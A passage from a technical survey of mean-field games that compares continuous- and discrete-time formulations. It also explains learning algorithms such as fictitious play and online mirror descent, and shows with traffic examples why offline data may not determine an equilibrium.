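So far, the costs and the law of motion have been known formulas, and the problem has been to find or describe an equilibrium. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) start instead from recorded play by up to ten thousand agents. They write that mean-field games provide tools for analysing populations in continuous time but "do not address the offline data-driven setting", where the learner has a fixed dataset and no further interaction.

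In this sentence, Li and colleagues state that the theory works in continuous time and that it does not explain how to learn from fixed data. They do not say that one causes the other, but their wording invites readers to infer that continuous time is what separates the theory from recorded data.

The statement about time is true of the works they cite for it, by Lasry and Lions, Huang and colleagues, and Cardaliaguet and colleagues, which all use continuous time. Their own game runs in discrete steps, and the only continuous time in their method is an artificial one, over which the generative model turns noise into a plan. Their analysis still relies on propagation of chaos and Lasry–Lions monotonicity, so these ideas do not require continuous time.

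### Why the theory began in continuous time

Laurière gives three reasons for working in continuous time and space: it is more natural for many applications, discretizing a continuous process is not trivial, and calculus can be used.

Continuous time simplifies each player's decision. Over a very short interval, she needs only the gradient of her value function at her own position to choose a velocity, whereas over a longer step she has to compare the values of all the places she might reach.

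Continuous time also separates the players' decisions from one another. In discrete time all $N$ players act at once, so one player's best action may depend on what the others do in the same step. To prove that an equilibrium of the finite game exists, Guo and Laurière therefore solve a one-move game for every time and every joint state, and choose one equilibrium of each. In continuous time, the interaction between two players' simultaneous actions has an effect of only order $h^2$ over a short interval of length $h$. Unless costs depend directly on the others' current actions, each player can therefore ignore those actions when choosing her own. Cecchin and Pelino study a continuous-time game with finitely many states, in which players choose their rates of jumping between states, and show that it has exactly one feedback equilibrium for each $N$.

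Noise adds a third advantage: when it acts in every direction, it usually prevents the jumps in best responses that occur in finite games.

### The same game in steps

None of these advantages is essential to the definition of a mean-field game. Take finitely many states $x$ and actions $a$, and times $0,1,\dots,T$. Let $m_t(x)$ be the share of players in state $x$ at time $t$, $f$ the running cost, $g$ the final cost and $P(x'\mid x,a,m)$ the probability of moving from $x$ to $x'$. Each condition for an equilibrium has a counterpart in the continuous theory:

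| | Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Value, backward | $V_t(x)=\min_a\{f(x,a,m_t)+\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a,m_t)V_{t+1}(x')\}$ | $-\partial_tu-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta u+H(x,Du)=F(x,m)$ |
| Final condition | $V_T(x)=g(x,m_T)$ | $u(T,x)=G(x,m(T))$ |
| Policy | $\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)$ uses only minimising actions | $a^*=-D_pH(x,Du)$ |
| Population, forward | $m_{t+1}(x')=\sum_{x,a}m_t(x)\pi_t(a\mid x)P(x'\mid x,a,m_t)$ | $\partial_tm-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta m-\operatorname{div}(m\,D_pH(x,Du))=0$ |
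| Initial condition | $m_0$ given | $m(0)=m_0$ |

A random walk connects the two columns. Suppose a player on a line can stand only at points a distance $\varepsilon$ apart and may move once every $\delta$ units of time. If she chooses velocity $a$, she steps right or left with probabilities

$$p_\pm=\frac{\sigma^2\delta}{2\varepsilon^2}\pm\frac{a\delta}{2\varepsilon}$$

and otherwise stays where she is. Her average movement per step is $a\delta$, and its variance is close to $\sigma^2\delta$. With a running cost of $\delta(L+F)$ per step, the backward recursion becomes

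$$\frac{V_t(x)-V_{t+\delta}(x)}{\delta}=\min_a\Big\{L(x,a)+a\,\frac{V(x+\varepsilon)-V(x-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon}\Big\}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{V(x+\varepsilon)-2V(x)+V(x-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}+F,$$

where every $V$ on the right is taken at time $t+\delta$. As $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ shrink, the quotients become derivatives, and this is the HJB equation. The same probabilities turn the forward recursion into the Fokker–Planck equation.

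Solving the continuous equations on such a grid therefore means solving a discrete-time game. The probabilities must not be negative, which requires $\delta\le\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=1$ and a hundred points per unit of length, one unit of time takes at least 10,000 steps, although other schemes allow longer steps. *Approximation of deterministic mean field games with control-affine dynamics* (2022) cites a paper by Hadikhanloo and Silva on the convergence of finite games to a continuous game without noise.

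The discrete-time theory is almost as old as the continuous one. Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2009), in *Discrete mean field games*, studied it both for its own sake and to address questions about numerical solution. In their game, players choose their transition probabilities directly. As in continuous time, the solution depends on both the initial distribution and the final cost, and a version of the Lasry–Lions argument shows that it is unique. They also prove that if the start and the end are both far from the present, the current distribution and values are exponentially close to those of a stationary equilibrium, up to a constant in the values.

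Gomes and colleagues also show how to smooth best responses without Brownian noise. They add $\epsilon\ln P_{ij}$ to the cost $c_{ij}$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, which penalises players for concentrating on one option. The unique best response is then

$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{-(c_{ij}+V_j)/\epsilon}}{\sum_k e^{-(c_{ik}+V_k)/\epsilon}},$$

which varies continuously with the population and the values. In the two-road game, a forecast that 51% will take the motorway makes it 0.4 minutes slower than the back road. Without the penalty, nobody would then take the motorway. With $\epsilon$ equal to one minute, about 40% would.

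Discrete-time models can also have infinitely many states. In *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, Saldi, Başar and Raginsky allow very general state spaces and let the population affect both costs and transitions. They prove that an equilibrium exists over an infinite horizon if costs and transitions vary continuously and discounting outpaces any growth in costs. *Continuous time finite state mean field games* (2012) and Cecchin and Pelino's work cover the opposite combination, continuous time with finitely many states, where two coupled systems of ordinary differential equations replace the partial differential equations.

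In 2016, Saldi and his co-authors wrote that there were relatively few results in discrete time. Ten years later, Guo and Laurière based a monograph on the discrete setting because it allowed them to present the essentials with simpler mathematics. Continuous-time theory is still ahead in some areas. For example, Guo and Laurière note that mathematicians have studied the convergence of exact finite-player equilibria less in discrete time.

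### Learning without a model in continuous time

The reverse combination, learning in continuous time, also exists. *Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control* (2026) cites an actor-critic method for continuous-time mean-field control and an error analysis of policy-gradient learning for continuous-time linear-quadratic problems with common noise. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022), a survey, cites work on linear-quadratic games in which players randomise their actions to explore.

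An actor-critic method alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and improving that policy. In continuous time, the estimate can come from Itô's formula. Let $w(t,x)$ be a guess at the expected remaining cost under the current policy, and let $c_s$ be the cost per unit of time that the player observes at time $s$. If the guess is right, then for every $t$ and $\delta$

$$\mathbb E\Big[w(t+\delta,X_{t+\delta})-w(t,X_t)+\int_t^{t+\delta}c_s\,ds\;\Big|\;X_t\Big]=0 .$$

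A learner can adjust $w$ until the observed values of this expression average to zero. This requires recorded states and costs, but no formula for the drift.

Improving the policy is harder, because an action held only briefly has little effect. For the quadratic movement cost, using velocity $a$ instead of the optimal $-Du$ for a time $\delta$ adds about $\delta|a+Du|^2/2$ to the total cost. If the velocity is wrong by one unit and $\delta=0.01$, the loss is 0.005, but random movement over the same interval changes the remaining cost by about 0.1 if $\sigma|Du|=1$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the Q-function approaches the same value for every action, so an algorithm designed for continuous time has to estimate the loss per unit of time instead.

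### What a solver must be given

The need for a known model does not go away in discrete time. To compute an equilibrium, a solver needs:

- the law of motion, $b$ and $\sigma$ or $P$, for every state, action and population distribution it may have to consider
- the running and final costs, over the same range
- the initial distribution and the horizon

A solver needs functions of the distribution because the equilibrium is not known in advance. For the two-road game, it may try a motorway share of 30%, then 60%, then 45%, and must calculate the travel time for each. It can do this with the formula $20+40p$, but not with a record of mornings on which the share was always 50%.

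Finite-difference methods use these inputs at every grid point, as the random walk shows. Neural-network solvers need them too, even though they involve training. One common kind represents $u$ and $m$ by two networks. The computer draws random times and positions, calculates how far the networks are from satisfying the HJB and Fokker–Planck equations there, and adjusts their weights to reduce the error. The error contains $H$, $F$ and $G$, so someone has to supply them. The training uses no observations of real players. These networks avoid the grid, which would have $10^{20}$ points if the state had ten coordinates with a hundred values each.

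Guo and Laurière's optimisation method for finite games has the same requirement. They construct a function that takes a candidate population flow and some auxiliary variables, and equals zero exactly at an equilibrium. One part of the function measures whether the flow obeys the transition probabilities, and others measure whether the players' choices are optimal. Evaluating the function requires the transition probabilities and rewards at the candidate flow.

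In *Numerical Methods for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control* (2021), Laurière acknowledges that the methods in his first seven chapters all rely on known costs, drift and volatility. He then turns to model-free learning methods because, he says, a realistic model is often very hard to find, and sometimes one cannot even guess the form of the dynamics.

### Four degrees of access

In a mean-field game, a learner's access to the system depends on whether she can choose the population distribution as well as the state and action.

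With a **known model**, she can calculate the cost and the transition probabilities for any state, action and distribution. No sampling is necessary.

With a **simulator**, she can choose the same three inputs, but has to estimate the transition probabilities by repeated sampling. Some simulators only run a whole population under a given policy, so she can study a distribution only if some policy produces it. *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems* (2020) mentions an earlier simulator-based Q-learning algorithm.

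In **live interaction**, the learner acts in the real system, and the other players determine the distribution. For example, a commuter can try the back road, but she cannot make 30% of the city use the motorway. *Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path* (2022) covers a learner who follows one path and has no oracle to supply the population's distribution.

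With **fixed data**, she chooses nothing. Other people's policies determined which states, actions and distributions are in the record.

In a single class of games, the assumption of a known model can be dropped without changing the treatment of time. Mishra, Vasal and Vishwanath (2020), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Mean Field Games*, begin with a discrete-time game for which an existing algorithm required known transition probabilities. They drop this requirement and learn the policy and the dynamics together, replacing the expectation over next states with observed next states. *Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly distinguishes planning with a model from learning by trial and error in mean-field control.

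Theorists have therefore worked with and without a known model in both continuous and discrete time, so the use of continuous time does not imply a lack of offline methods. Rewriting the HJB and Fokker–Planck equations as recursions would not help someone who has only a dataset, because the recursions contain $P$, $f$ and $g$, which she does not know. Offline learning differs from the classical theory in that the model is unknown, while the choice of time is largely a convention.

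Li and colleagues are therefore right that the classical theory does not solve the offline problem. But their claim that no earlier work on mean-field games addressed it is too strong, because some learning algorithms for these games already used fixed data.

### When the choice of time affects the data

The choice between continuous and discrete time matters when a process runs continuously but the data record it only at intervals. For example, a car that circles a ring road once an hour and another that circles it twice an hour both look parked in photos taken from the same spot once an hour.

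Random processes can be almost as hard to tell apart. Suppose people switch between two messaging services at rate $\lambda$ per month in either direction. The probability that someone is on the other service after time $\delta$ is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-e^{-2\lambda\delta}\big).$$

With monthly records, this probability is 49.9% for $\lambda=3$ and 50.0% for $\lambda=5$. Reducing the standard error to the size of that difference would take about 170,000 independent observations. With records every three days, the probabilities are 22.6% and 31.6%, and a few hundred observations are enough.

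Observing a player's position more often over a fixed period helps to estimate its volatility much more than its drift. Suppose the position follows $dX=b\,dt+\sigma\,dW$ with constant drift $b$ and volatility $\sigma=1$, and the record covers 100 units of time. A hundred evenly spaced observations give $\sigma^2$ to within about 14%, and a million give it to within about 0.14%. But the best estimate of the drift is the total displacement divided by the total time, and its standard error is 0.1 in both cases. Players usually act through the drift, so the drift is what a learner most needs to know. Estimating it better requires a longer record or more players.

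A further difficulty is that the crowd keeps moving between observations. Suppose traffic is the same at 7.10 on two mornings, but many people leave home at 7.12 on one of them. A driver with the same position and action at 7.10 on both mornings then has a different chance of reaching the next junction by 7.20. Transition probabilities estimated from ten-minute records under one policy may therefore be wrong under another, even if the initial distribution is the same. Guo and Laurière's transition probabilities depend on the joint distribution of states and actions, which removes this problem if everyone keeps to the same action until the next observation and there is no common noise in between. If people change their actions between observations, the observations have to be more frequent.

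## Learning an equilibrium through interaction

A learner who can generate new experience does not need a formula for the travel time at every share of drivers on the motorway. She can let a population use some policy, record the resulting flow, and let a single player try actions in it. Most learning algorithms for mean-field games repeat this with different policies until a single player could gain little by deviating. From here on, players maximise rewards.

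### Exploitability

Let $\mu^\pi$ be the population flow when everyone uses policy $\pi$, and let $J(\pi';\mu)$ be the expected total reward of a player who uses $\pi'$ while the population follows $\mu$. Guo and Laurière define the exploitability of $\pi$ as

$$\mathcal E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';\mu^\pi)-J(\pi;\mu^\pi).$$

Both terms use the flow $\mu^\pi$, because one player's deviation does not change it. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ is an equilibrium policy.

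In the two-road game, a policy is a probability $p$ of taking the motorway. If $p=0.3$, the motorway takes 32 minutes and the back road 40, so the average journey takes 37.6 minutes. A driver who always took the motorway would save 5.6 minutes, and this saving is the policy's exploitability. The planner's policy, $p=0.25$, has the shortest average journey but an exploitability of 7.5 minutes.

A modeller cannot tell from low exploitability which equilibrium an algorithm has found. In *Bench-MFG*, Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared eight algorithms on a range of small games. In a game with two beach bars and players who like company, two of the algorithms reached different equilibria. Exploitability is also hard to measure without a model, because a learner that misses the best deviation will underestimate it. Magnino and colleagues used the true model to evaluate even the policies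 that their algorithms had learned without it.

### Fixed-point iteration

In the steps below, *new data* marks each point where the algorithm needs fresh experience from the population that its current policy creates. If the model is known, a calculation can replace it. Fixed-point iteration starts from any policy $\pi^1$ and repeats two steps:

1. Let everyone use $\pi^k$ and record the flow $\mu^k$. *New data.*
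2. Find a best response $\pi^{k+1}$ to $\mu^k$, for example by letting one player in that population learn by trial and error. *New data.*

If 30% of drivers start on the motorway in the two-road game, play alternates forever, as described earlier, with everyone on the motorway in one round and nobody in the next. From the second round on, exploitability is 20 minutes, because the motorway takes 60 minutes when full and 20 when empty, while the back road takes 40.

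The iteration converges if the map $\Phi$ from one flow to the next is a *contraction*, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two flows by at least a fixed factor $\kappa<1$. The error then falls by that factor in every round. But Magnino and colleagues point out that no interesting game with finitely many states and actions has this property. If every flow has a single best response, that response is deterministic, and a finite game has only finitely many deterministic policies. A contraction is continuous, so $\Phi$ cannot jump between the finitely many flows these policies produce and must be constant. In their example of a contractive game, the penalty for moving is so large that players stay where they are whatever the crowd does.

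### Fictitious play

George Brown introduced *fictitious play* for ordinary games in 1951, and Cardaliaguet and Saeed Hadikhanloo adapted it to mean-field games in 2017. Players respond to the average of all past flows instead of the latest one:

1. Let everyone use $\pi^k$ and record the flow $\mu^k$, here as a joint distribution of states and actions. *New data.*
2. Update the average, $\bar\mu^k=\frac{k-1}{k}\bar\mu^{k-1}+\frac1k\mu^k$.
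3. Find a best response $\pi^{k+1}$ to $\bar\mu^k$. *New data*, from a player who faces the average flow.

With the same start, the second round again puts everyone on the motorway, but the average is $(30+100)/2=65\%$. At that share the motorway is slower, so the next response is 0% and the average falls to $130/3\approx43.3\%$. The responses keep alternating between 0% and 100%, while the average is $50+30/k$ per cent after an even number of rounds $k$ and $50-20/k$ per cent after an odd number. The exploitability of the average is 38 seconds after 10 rounds and 3.6 seconds after 100. The algorithm therefore returns the average rather than the latest best response, whose exploitability does not fall.

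Step 3 requires experience of a flow that no single past policy produced. If the crowd affects only rewards, a learner can create this flow by splitting the population into $k$ equal groups, each using a different past policy. If the crowd also affects transitions, the mixed population may move differently from the average, so the learner needs a simulator that accepts any distribution. At the end, the share of players taking each action in each state of $\bar\mu^k$ defines an average policy, but Guo and Laurière warn that a population using this policy may not reproduce $\bar\mu^k$ exactly.

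Monotonicity explains why averaging works. Suppose the crowd affects only rewards, and write $\langle r(\mu),d\rangle$ for the total reward against flow $\mu$ of a policy whose own state–action distributions are $d$. Let $\beta$ be the distributions of the best response to $\bar\mu$, so that the exploitability of the average is $\mathcal E=\langle r(\bar\mu),\beta-\bar\mu\rangle$. If we treat $k$ as continuous, the average moves according to $\dot{\bar\mu}=(\beta-\bar\mu)/k$. Changes in $\beta$ have no first-order effect on $\mathcal E$, because $\beta$ is already optimal, so

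$$\dot{\mathcal E}=\Big\langle \tfrac{d}{dk}r(\bar\mu),\,\beta-\bar\mu\Big\rangle-\big\langle r(\bar\mu),\dot{\bar\mu}\big\rangle=k\,\Big\langle \tfrac{d}{dk}r(\bar\mu),\,\dot{\bar\mu}\Big\rangle-\frac{\mathcal E}{k}.$$

Under Lasry–Lions monotonicity, rewards fall on average where the crowd grows, so the first term on the right is at most zero. Exploitability then falls at least as fast as $1/k$. Guo and Laurière report that Sarah Perrin and others proved convergence of this continuous version in 2020. *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) also proves convergence under monotonicity, for games in which players decide when to stop and a bonus for randomising smooths their choices.

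A potential can replace monotonicity. In fictitious play, the best response to $\bar\mu$ maximises a linear approximation of the potential at $\bar\mu$, and the average moves slightly towards that response. These are the steps of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to optimise a function over a convex set. *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026) studies fictitious play in potential games that are not monotone, including those in which players respond to one another's actions. It also proves that a planner who improves the potential by gradient steps, using only local information, converges to an equilibrium of the game.

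### Online mirror descent

Finding a best response means solving a whole decision problem in every round. *Online mirror descent* only evaluates the current policy. It keeps a running total $\bar Q^k$ of action values, starting from any initial values, and draws each new policy from that total:

1. Let everyone use $\pi^k$ and record the flow $\mu^k$. *New data.*
2. Estimate $Q^k(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing with $\pi^k$, against the flow $\mu^k$. *New data.*
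3. Add it to the total, $\bar Q^{k+1}=\bar Q^k+Q^k$.
4. Set the new policy to the *softmax* of the total,

$$\pi^{k+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\bar Q^{k+1}(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\bar Q^{k+1}(s,a')/\tau}} .$$

All these quantities may also depend on time. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how fast the policy changes. In the two-road game, the ratio of motorway to back-road drivers is multiplied in each round by $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the number of minutes the motorway saves. At 30% it saves 8 minutes. With $\tau=20$ minutes, the ratio rises from $0.3/0.7\approx0.43$ to 0.64, which is a share of 39%. The three algorithms then compare as follows:

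| Round | Fixed-point iteration | Fictitious play (average) | Mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 100% | 65% | 39% |
| 3 | 0% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 57.5% | 47.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 46% | 48.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 53% | 50.0% |

Mirror descent does best here, but only at a suitable temperature $\tau$. Near the even split, each round multiplies the error by about $1-10/\tau$, so the error grows when $\tau$ is below 5 minutes. With $\tau=3$ minutes, the share ends up alternating between about 95% and 5%.

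The known convergence proofs assume that rewards are monotone and that the crowd does not affect transitions. Yardim and colleagues list a rate of order $1/\varepsilon$ for reaching exploitability $\varepsilon$ with either mirror descent or fictitious play, but that rate is for continuous-time versions of the algorithms. Guo and Laurière note that a version that runs in rounds needs its own analysis, with conditions on the step size.

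### Does regularisation change the answer?

Fixed-point iteration can converge if players respond less abruptly. A common way to achieve this is *regularisation*, which replaces the best response with a softmax of the optimal action values, as in the smoothed responses of Gomes and colleagues. Yardim and colleagues object that convergence results for stationary games, in which the distribution stays constant over time, need heavy regularisation, which leaves a non-vanishing bias in the computed equilibrium.

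To see the size of this bias, suppose roadworks lengthen the back road to 50 minutes, so that the equilibrium share on the motorway is 75%. The softmax response is

$$B(p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(40p-30)/\tau}},$$

and its slope is never steeper than $-10/\tau$. A temperature above 10 minutes therefore makes it a contraction. With $\tau=12$ the iteration converges, but to 61%. The motorway then takes 44.5 minutes, and a driver could save 2.1 minutes on average by always using it.

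Smaller steps allow less regularisation. In *damped* iteration, the new guess is $(1-\alpha)$ times the old one plus $\alpha$ times the response. With $\alpha=0.1$, a temperature of 1 minute is high enough for the iteration to converge in this game. It settles at 73%, where deviating saves only 16 seconds. Guo and Laurière prove that damping works whenever the gap $\mu-\Phi(\mu)$ between guess and response is strongly monotone and Lipschitz and $\alpha$ is small enough. Damping does not always help when players want to be alike. In their example with two actions, a small imbalance in the guess produces a larger one in the response at low temperatures. The iteration then moves away from the even split however small $\alpha$ is, although the even split is an equilibrium.

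Mirror descent offers a better reply, because it also uses a softmax but does not have this bias. Its update is equivalent to

$$\pi^{k+1}(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q^k(s,a)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\big\|\,\pi^k(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big\},$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty discourages departures from the previous policy and not from a fixed one. Once the policy stops changing, the penalty is zero, so the algorithm can converge to the original equilibrium. With the roadworks, it settles at 75% if the temperature is high enough. The objection therefore applies to methods that regularise towards a fixed policy, and a modeller can measure its force by computing exploitability in the original game.

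### Mirror descent with neural networks

If states and actions fit in a table, adding up action values is easy. For larger problems, a neural network estimates $Q^k$, and adding the weights of two networks does not give the sum of their outputs, so the learner would have to store one network for every round and evaluate them all at every decision.

Brunnbauer, Lemmel and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, who adapt mirror descent to fixed data, describe how an earlier paper by Laurière and others avoids this. The current policy already contains the sum, because taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives

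$$\tau\ln\pi^k(a\mid s)=\bar Q^k(s,a)-c^k(s),$$

where $c^k(s)$ is the same for all actions. Adding a constant to all the values in a state does not change their softmax. The new policy is therefore the softmax of

$$\tilde Q^k(s,a)=Q^k(s,a)+\tau\ln\pi^k(a\mid s),$$

and the learner needs only the latest policy.

She can also train a network to estimate $\tilde Q^k$ directly. Substituting $Q^k=\tilde Q^k-\tau\ln\pi^k$ into the Bellman equation for the current policy gives

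$$\tilde Q^k(s,a)=r(s,a,\mu^k)+\tau\ln\pi^k(a\mid s)+\mathbb E\big[\tilde Q^k(s',a')-\tau\ln\pi^k(a'\mid s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that $\pi^k$ chooses there. With discounting, a factor $\gamma$ multiplies the expectation. The algorithm collects transitions from the population that uses $\pi^k$ (*new data*) and adjusts the network until the two sides agree on average. Because the learner adds the logarithm of her own policy to the reward, researchers named the method after Baron Munchausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

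Some versions multiply the first logarithm by a factor below 1, which brings back part of the bias. In a game with one move, a factor of 0.9 makes the algorithm converge to a softmax response with a temperature of $0.1\tau$.

### Policies that observe the population

The policies so far depend only on time and the player's own state, so each suits one starting distribution. After the burst water main, the commuters would have to learn a new policy. A *population-dependent policy* $\pi_t(a\mid s,\mu)$ also takes the current distribution as input. It is a learned counterpart of the rule for the best velocity at any time, position and distribution, which players can derive from a solution $U$ of the master equation.

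A learner can train such a policy by starting the population from many distributions. At each step she feeds the current distribution into the policy network, lets everyone act and records what happens. This again requires new data in every round. With common noise, she also has to sample many sequences of common shocks. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) uses deep reinforcement learning for this case. The trained network replaces a table of $U$, which would be impossibly large, but it has to generalise to distributions that did not come up in training.

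The value of an action can depend on the population's policy as well as its current distribution. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger et al., 2026) proves this with a two-step game in which two population policies produce the same distribution at first and different distributions later. A function $Q(s,a,\mu)$ is therefore well defined only for a given population policy, which changes in every round of training. Even after training, the values could depend on which equilibrium the players follow, which is also why the master equation needs a unique equilibrium.

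### Results in experiments

Guo and Laurière compared the algorithms on a crowd moving through a concert room, a grid of 15 by 15 cells including the walls, over 20 steps. After 1,000 rounds, fixed-point iteration was still oscillating. Mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 had the lowest exploitability, 0.0077 in units of reward, and 0.00075 when random pushes often disturbed people's movements. But when the penalty for crowding was ten times higher, exploitability stayed high with the same step size. At this higher penalty and without random pushes, exploitability was 0.66 with a step size ten times smaller and 0.53 with fictitious play using softmax responses. Guo and Laurière calculated all flows from the known model, so sampling error did not cause the oscillations.

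Magnino and colleagues also found mirror descent sensitive to its settings. On randomly generated games with 25 states and 10 actions, its average exploitability was about 1.4, compared with less than 0.003 for fictitious play. Fictitious play also converged in several games that are not monotone, where no theorem guarantees it. Plain fixed-point iteration did as well as fictitious play on these larger random games, and Magnino and colleagues recommend always trying it first. In a preliminary test, they replaced the exact best responses in fictitious play with ones that two standard deep-learning algorithms found by trial and error. Final exploitability was similar, although the learning curves differed.

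Using the mean-field limit can reduce computing time. On a small road network with 50 drivers, Guo and Laurière needed about 120 seconds for twenty rounds of a standard algorithm on the exact game, and 0.076 seconds for twenty rounds of mirror descent on the mean-field version. They did not run the two methods to the same accuracy, so the comparison covers only the time per round.

### Hard to compute, but not hard to sample

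Without monotonicity, a potential or a contraction, computing an equilibrium can be very hard even if the model is known. Yardim and colleagues prove that the problem is *PPAD-complete*, which means it is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. Under a standard conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm solves a PPAD-complete problem. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is also PPAD-complete.

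The result holds for games with only two time steps in which the crowd does not affect transitions. One proof turns any two-player game into a mean-field game. Half the population plays as player 1 and half as player 2. In the first step everyone chooses a strategy, and in the second everyone receives the average payoff of that strategy against the other half. Solving the mean-field game would therefore solve the two-player game. The mean-field limit removes the difficulty that comes from the number of players, but not the difficulty of the strategic problem. In stationary games where the crowd affects transitions, even finding a distribution that stays constant under a given policy can be just as hard.

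These results concern computing time. The amount of experience a learner needs is a separate question, and the answer is more favourable. Huang, He and Krause (2024) conclude that, for a learner who works with explicit models, finding an equilibrium is statistically no harder than learning in a single-player problem. Their learner knows the rewards and has a finite set $\mathcal M$ of candidate models for the transitions, one of which is true. She eliminates candidates in rounds:

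1. Choose a reference policy $\pi$ for the whole population.
2. Find a policy for a single player on which the remaining models disagree most, and sample paths of a player who uses it while everyone else uses $\pi$. *New data.*
3. Discard the models that make these paths too unlikely. Repeat step 2 until the remaining models nearly agree.
4. Stop if $\pi$ is nearly an equilibrium. Otherwise choose a new reference policy.

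With well-chosen reference policies, each round either finds an approximate equilibrium or eliminates at least half the models, so a million candidates require at most 20 rounds. If each of the $H$ steps has a reward between 0 and $1/H$, the number of sampled paths needed to reach exploitability $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ is at most of order

$$\frac{H^7}{\varepsilon^2}\,(1+L_rH)^2\,D\,\log^3\frac{|\mathcal M|}{\delta},$$

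up to further logarithmic factors. Here $L_r$ is the Lipschitz constant of the rewards with respect to the distribution. The number $D$ measures how many different state–action pairs a learner may have to try before she can predict the others, and it is at most the number of pairs in a table. The theorem requires neither monotonicity nor a contraction. It is a worst-case guarantee and far from a practical budget, since $H^7/\varepsilon^2$ is already a billion for $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

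Learning takes this few samples because an equilibrium can be checked locally. If two models predict the same experience for a player while everyone else uses $\pi$, and $\pi$ is nearly an equilibrium in one of them, then it is nearly an equilibrium in the other. In the original two-road game, travel times on mornings with an even split are enough to confirm that this split is an equilibrium. A planner who wants the shortest average journey also needs the travel times at other splits. Huang, He and Krause prove that the planner's problem can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of states.

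The comparison with single-agent learning depends on the size of $\mathcal M$. If the transitions can be any Lipschitz function of the distribution, $\log|\mathcal M|$ can grow exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states and shares recorded to the nearest tenth, there are about 20 million distributions, each with its own transition probabilities. The bound is useful when the models have a moderate number of parameters, or when the distribution matters only through a few averages. The algorithm also must search over all policies on a fine grid, so Huang, He and Krause propose a faster heuristic for practical use.

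Later work has not removed the need for such assumptions. Guo and Laurière cite a 2025 paper by Ocello and others with finite-sample guarantees for games in which players care about their long-run average reward. Summing up the field in late 2026, they write that such results typically rely on contraction, regularisation, monotonicity, a suitable class of models or access to suitable samples. They still list sample-efficient learning without a model as an open challenge.

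The sampling assumption in Huang, He and Krause's theorem is strong because the learner sets the policy of the whole population and, separately, the policy of one player. This is realistic for a simulator or a centrally controlled fleet of vehicles, but a city cannot make every commuter adopt a new policy each time an algorithm needs data on the resulting traffic.

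## Why a fixed dataset may not determine an equilibrium

A city may have years of travel records even if it cannot experiment on its commuters. To find an equilibrium from these records, a learner has to judge each candidate policy in the population that would result if everyone adopted it, but the records cover only populations that existed. If a new policy would move half the drivers from the motorway to the back road, the data may contain no travel times for a back road that crowded, and no information about how traffic moves on it. More months of the same traffic would make the existing estimates more precise without supplying the missing data.

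Makkar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the situations a learner must evaluate can differ from the recorded ones. If everyone changes policy, the population flow changes, which may change the rewards and transition probabilities that each player faces. If one player deviates, the flow stays the same and only her own states and actions change. For example, a learner evaluating one driver's switch to a farm track needs data on the track in ordinary traffic, but evaluating a policy that sends every driver down the track requires data on it when it is jammed.

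Exploitability involves both shifts. The learner has to predict the population flow that the policy creates, and then how well a deviating player would do in that flow, perhaps in states that no other player visits. An ordinary single-agent problem has no population, so only the decision-maker's own states and actions can differ from those in the dataset.

### Two games that fit the same record

Suppose a share $p$ of drivers takes route A, which costs $p$, and the rest take route B. The learner knows the formula for A but not the one for B. On every recorded morning, 90% of drivers took A, at a cost of 0.9, and the others took B, at a cost of 0.2. Two games fit this record. In game 1, B costs $1.1-p$, which is 0.1 plus the share of drivers who use it. In game 2, B always costs 0.2.

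| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of B when $p=0.9$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Equilibrium share on A | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Exploitability of $p=0.55$ | 0 | 0.19 |
| Exploitability of $p=0.2$ | 0.56 | 0 |

If the learner assumes game 2 but the true game is game 1, 20% of drivers take route A at a cost of 0.2 and 80% take route B at a cost of 0.9. The average cost is 0.76, and a driver who always took A would save 0.56. If the mistake is reversed, the average cost is about 0.39 and a driver who always took B would save 0.19.

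Although the record covers both actions, even unlimited data of the same kind would not help, because both games produce exactly the same data. The uniqueness theorems do not help either. Each game satisfies Lasry–Lions monotonicity and has a single equilibrium, but the learner does not know which game she is in. If she chooses $p\approx0.45$, her exploitability is about 0.11 in either game. No other choice has a lower worst case, even if she randomises, so no algorithm can guarantee an exploitability below about 0.11 from this record.

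Large populations make the problem worse. If ten drivers each take A with probability 0.9, at most 55% of them do so on about one morning in 600, so the learner eventually sees how long B takes when it is busy. With a hundred drivers, the probability of such a morning is about $2\times10^{-19}$. Averaging makes a large population predictable, but it also removes the variation she could have learned from. Common noise can restore some of that variation. A snowfall might push many drivers onto route B, but it would also slow the traffic directly, so the learner would have to separate the effect of the snow from that of the crowd.

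### What would settle the question

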